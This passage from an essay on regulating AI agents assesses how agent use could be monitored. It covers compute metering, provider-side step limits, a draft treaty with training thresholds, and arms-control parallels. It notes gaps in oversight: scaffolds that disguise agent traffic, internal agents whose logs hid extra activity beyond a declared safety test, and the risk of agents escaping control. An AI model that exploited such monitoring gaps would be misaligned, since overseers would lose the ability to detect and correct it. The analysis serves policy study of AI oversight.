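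A scaffold leaves even less to inspect because it can be so short. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for months. One person's agent uses far less power than a power meter's measurement error. Baker and colleagues accept that even small-scale use of a powerful model might be dangerous, and suggest that only two of their six layers, the chip features and the devices between chips, might be able to detect it.

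Agents used inside companies are a different problem, because they may run on thousands of chips without the public seeing them. An inspector can buy and test a company's products, but this doesn't reveal the systems the company keeps for itself. The company might also recognise the inspector's requests and answer them more carefully than usual.

During the attack on Hugging Face, a complete account of OpenAI's chips could have correctly shown that they were running a declared safety test. An inspector would have had to read the agents' logs to see what else the agents were doing. A rule on internal use therefore needs inspectors inside the company, or employees who can safely report what they see.

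### What a few companies could enforce

There is a reasonable case that enforcement is less hopeless than it sounds. Training a leading model requires a very large number of scarce chips, and few companies make them. Aguirre would therefore build limits on computation into the chips, much as phone makers build in security features. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied depend on three companies' models, and even a homemade scaffold that uses one of these models has to send every step to the servers of the company that developed it.

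The Lisbon booking, for example, might take forty requests, each containing the record of the job so far. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could look for this pattern and refuse to continue after ten steps unless a person confirms. They could also allow only licensed customers to connect models to software tools that make payments. A government would then supervise three companies instead of millions of users.

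Such a rule would catch most ordinary agents, but it would miss some and mistake some people for agents. Some scaffolds, including mini-SWE-agent, can extract the next command from the model's ordinary text, so the developer would have to judge from the content whether a program or a person is using the model. A programmer who pastes error messages into a chat window would look much like an agent. Anthropic has also had trouble working out which requests come from the same agent. The rule would also have the three companies supervise everyone except themselves.

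How long the rule stayed useful would depend on how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. If open-weight models also lag by roughly six months, anyone with enough hardware could run an unrestricted agent as good as today's best by the middle of 2027.

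The rule would still cover newer models, so it could delay each advance in homemade agents by about six months. That may be enough time to fix software before a new kind of attack becomes common. But if agents become catastrophically dangerous at some fixed level of ability, the rule would only delay people outside the three companies from getting agents that capable.

### A treaty that would last longer

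To gain more than a few months, governments would have to control training and publication in every country that could produce such models. Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty for this, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the speed Shavit assumes, would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

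The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence and would let people keep using existing models, so today's agents would remain legal. The provision closest to a rule on agency would require monitored training runs to use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues want the list to exclude new algorithms, but the parties could also exclude reinforcement learning on long tasks. Inspectors would then need access to training data and reward programs, which Shavit's transcripts might provide.

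Like Aguirre's caps on computation, the treaty's limits would weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, the time until an unmonitored run of 10²² operations could match a banned run of 10²⁴ is:

```
ln(100) / ln(3)  =  about 4.2 years
```

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms. They admit that such a restriction is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but think it is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. The treaty could not undo the release of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025 that people already have copies of and that took four to five times as much computation to train as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers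 finish a model that is dangerous to run, governments will have to control its use as well as training, with more intrusive inspections than the treaty provides.

### Why some technologies are hard to ban

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why rival states have reached arms control agreements on some technologies but not on others that seem just as worth limiting. Their answer depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the economy use it (integration).

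Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for the combination of two problems that are each manageable alone. When a technology's permitted and banned uses are hard to distinguish, a treaty needs close inspections. When the technology is also widespread, those inspections reveal too many secrets unrelated to the treaty.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Fair prospects, with limited inspections: warships, aircraft |
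| Hard to distinguish | Fair prospects, with close inspections: nuclear technology | Dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970 |

A technology can move between these groups, as long-range missiles did. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze the number of missiles each had. The rockets that carried warheads used the same launch pads and boosters as those that carried satellites, so the Americans asked for inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in hardened silos and space rockets had grown larger, so each side could tell them apart from a distance. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

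By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, the Americans refused, and three rounds of talks failed.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 29 periods in the history of 24 technologies. Only five periods fall in the dead zone, and one of those concerns motor vehicles, which few governments have probably ever wanted to ban. Chemical weapons and modern biotechnology get the same scores, since both have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, with few military roles and many civilian ones. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biotechnology in the dead zone. The chemical weapons treaty has strict inspections and the biological weapons treaty has none, so something other than these two properties must explain the difference.

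They expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and agents fit the description well. An agent and a chatbot can run the same model on the same chips in the same data centre, and differ only in the scaffold. Businesses and armed forces use the same few models for many purposes, so an inspector who looked closely enough to find a forbidden agent might also learn about weapons, customers and trade secrets.

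Baker and colleagues' sealed computers are the best reply to this argument. If a test can examine a model and report only "pass" or "fail", close inspection need not reveal much. The history of missiles suggests another remedy, which is for developers to keep separate models for long tasks and run them in separate facilities. Outsiders could then distinguish agents from tools more easily, though companies would have little reason to make this separation voluntarily.

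### Nuclear tests

The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing succeeded partly because it covered only what countries could detect. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because a small one could look like an earthquake on distant instruments, and the two superpowers could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Both moved their testing underground and continued for nearly three decades.

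Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to detect. A treaty covering only these runs would probably push developers towards smaller runs and better scaffolds, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty pushed nuclear testing underground. A treaty on large runs could still be worth having. Underground tests released far less fallout, so the 1963 treaty removed much of the danger to public health. A ban on large runs would likewise remove much of the danger from AI if only the largest models could cause a catastrophe.

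The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, even though its worldwide network of sensors detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Several countries whose ratification the treaty requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, is a closer parallel to a ban on agents. Whether it prohibits work depends on the purpose, so a laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The equipment is much the same in both cases, and the convention has no inspectors.

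The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

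The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for well over a decade, which suggests that whistleblowers can't be relied on to expose AI agents built in secret. An AI company in a democracy would find such secrecy much harder to maintain, because its staff can resign, talk to journalists and move to a rival. A state programme with closed laboratories might manage it.

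Countries spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would expose commercial and biodefence secrets without reliably catching cheats. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts both objections, and AI companies could make them too.

### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have met, mostly in Geneva, to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. Of the three cases, only this one concerns the same distinction as a restriction on agents, between systems that act on their own and systems that a person directs. By the end of 2025, the talks had produced eleven guiding principles and a draft text still under negotiation, but no treaty. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and some military powers oppose binding rules.

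Verification would be difficult even if everyone agreed. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting, as the charity's approved and overnight runs did. Someone examining the wreckage after an attack could not tell whether a person had approved it. An inspector could read the software beforehand, but an army could change it the next day.

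For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of limiting what others possess. For AI, such a rule might forbid anyone's agents from breaking into another country's hospitals or power stations, whatever model or scaffold they use. Victims would notice many violations without inspecting anybody, though they would still have to work out who was responsible. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states can respond only after the damage is done. Some damage can be repaired, as when a hospital restores its records from a backup, but no later penalty would help if an agent had permanently escaped human control.
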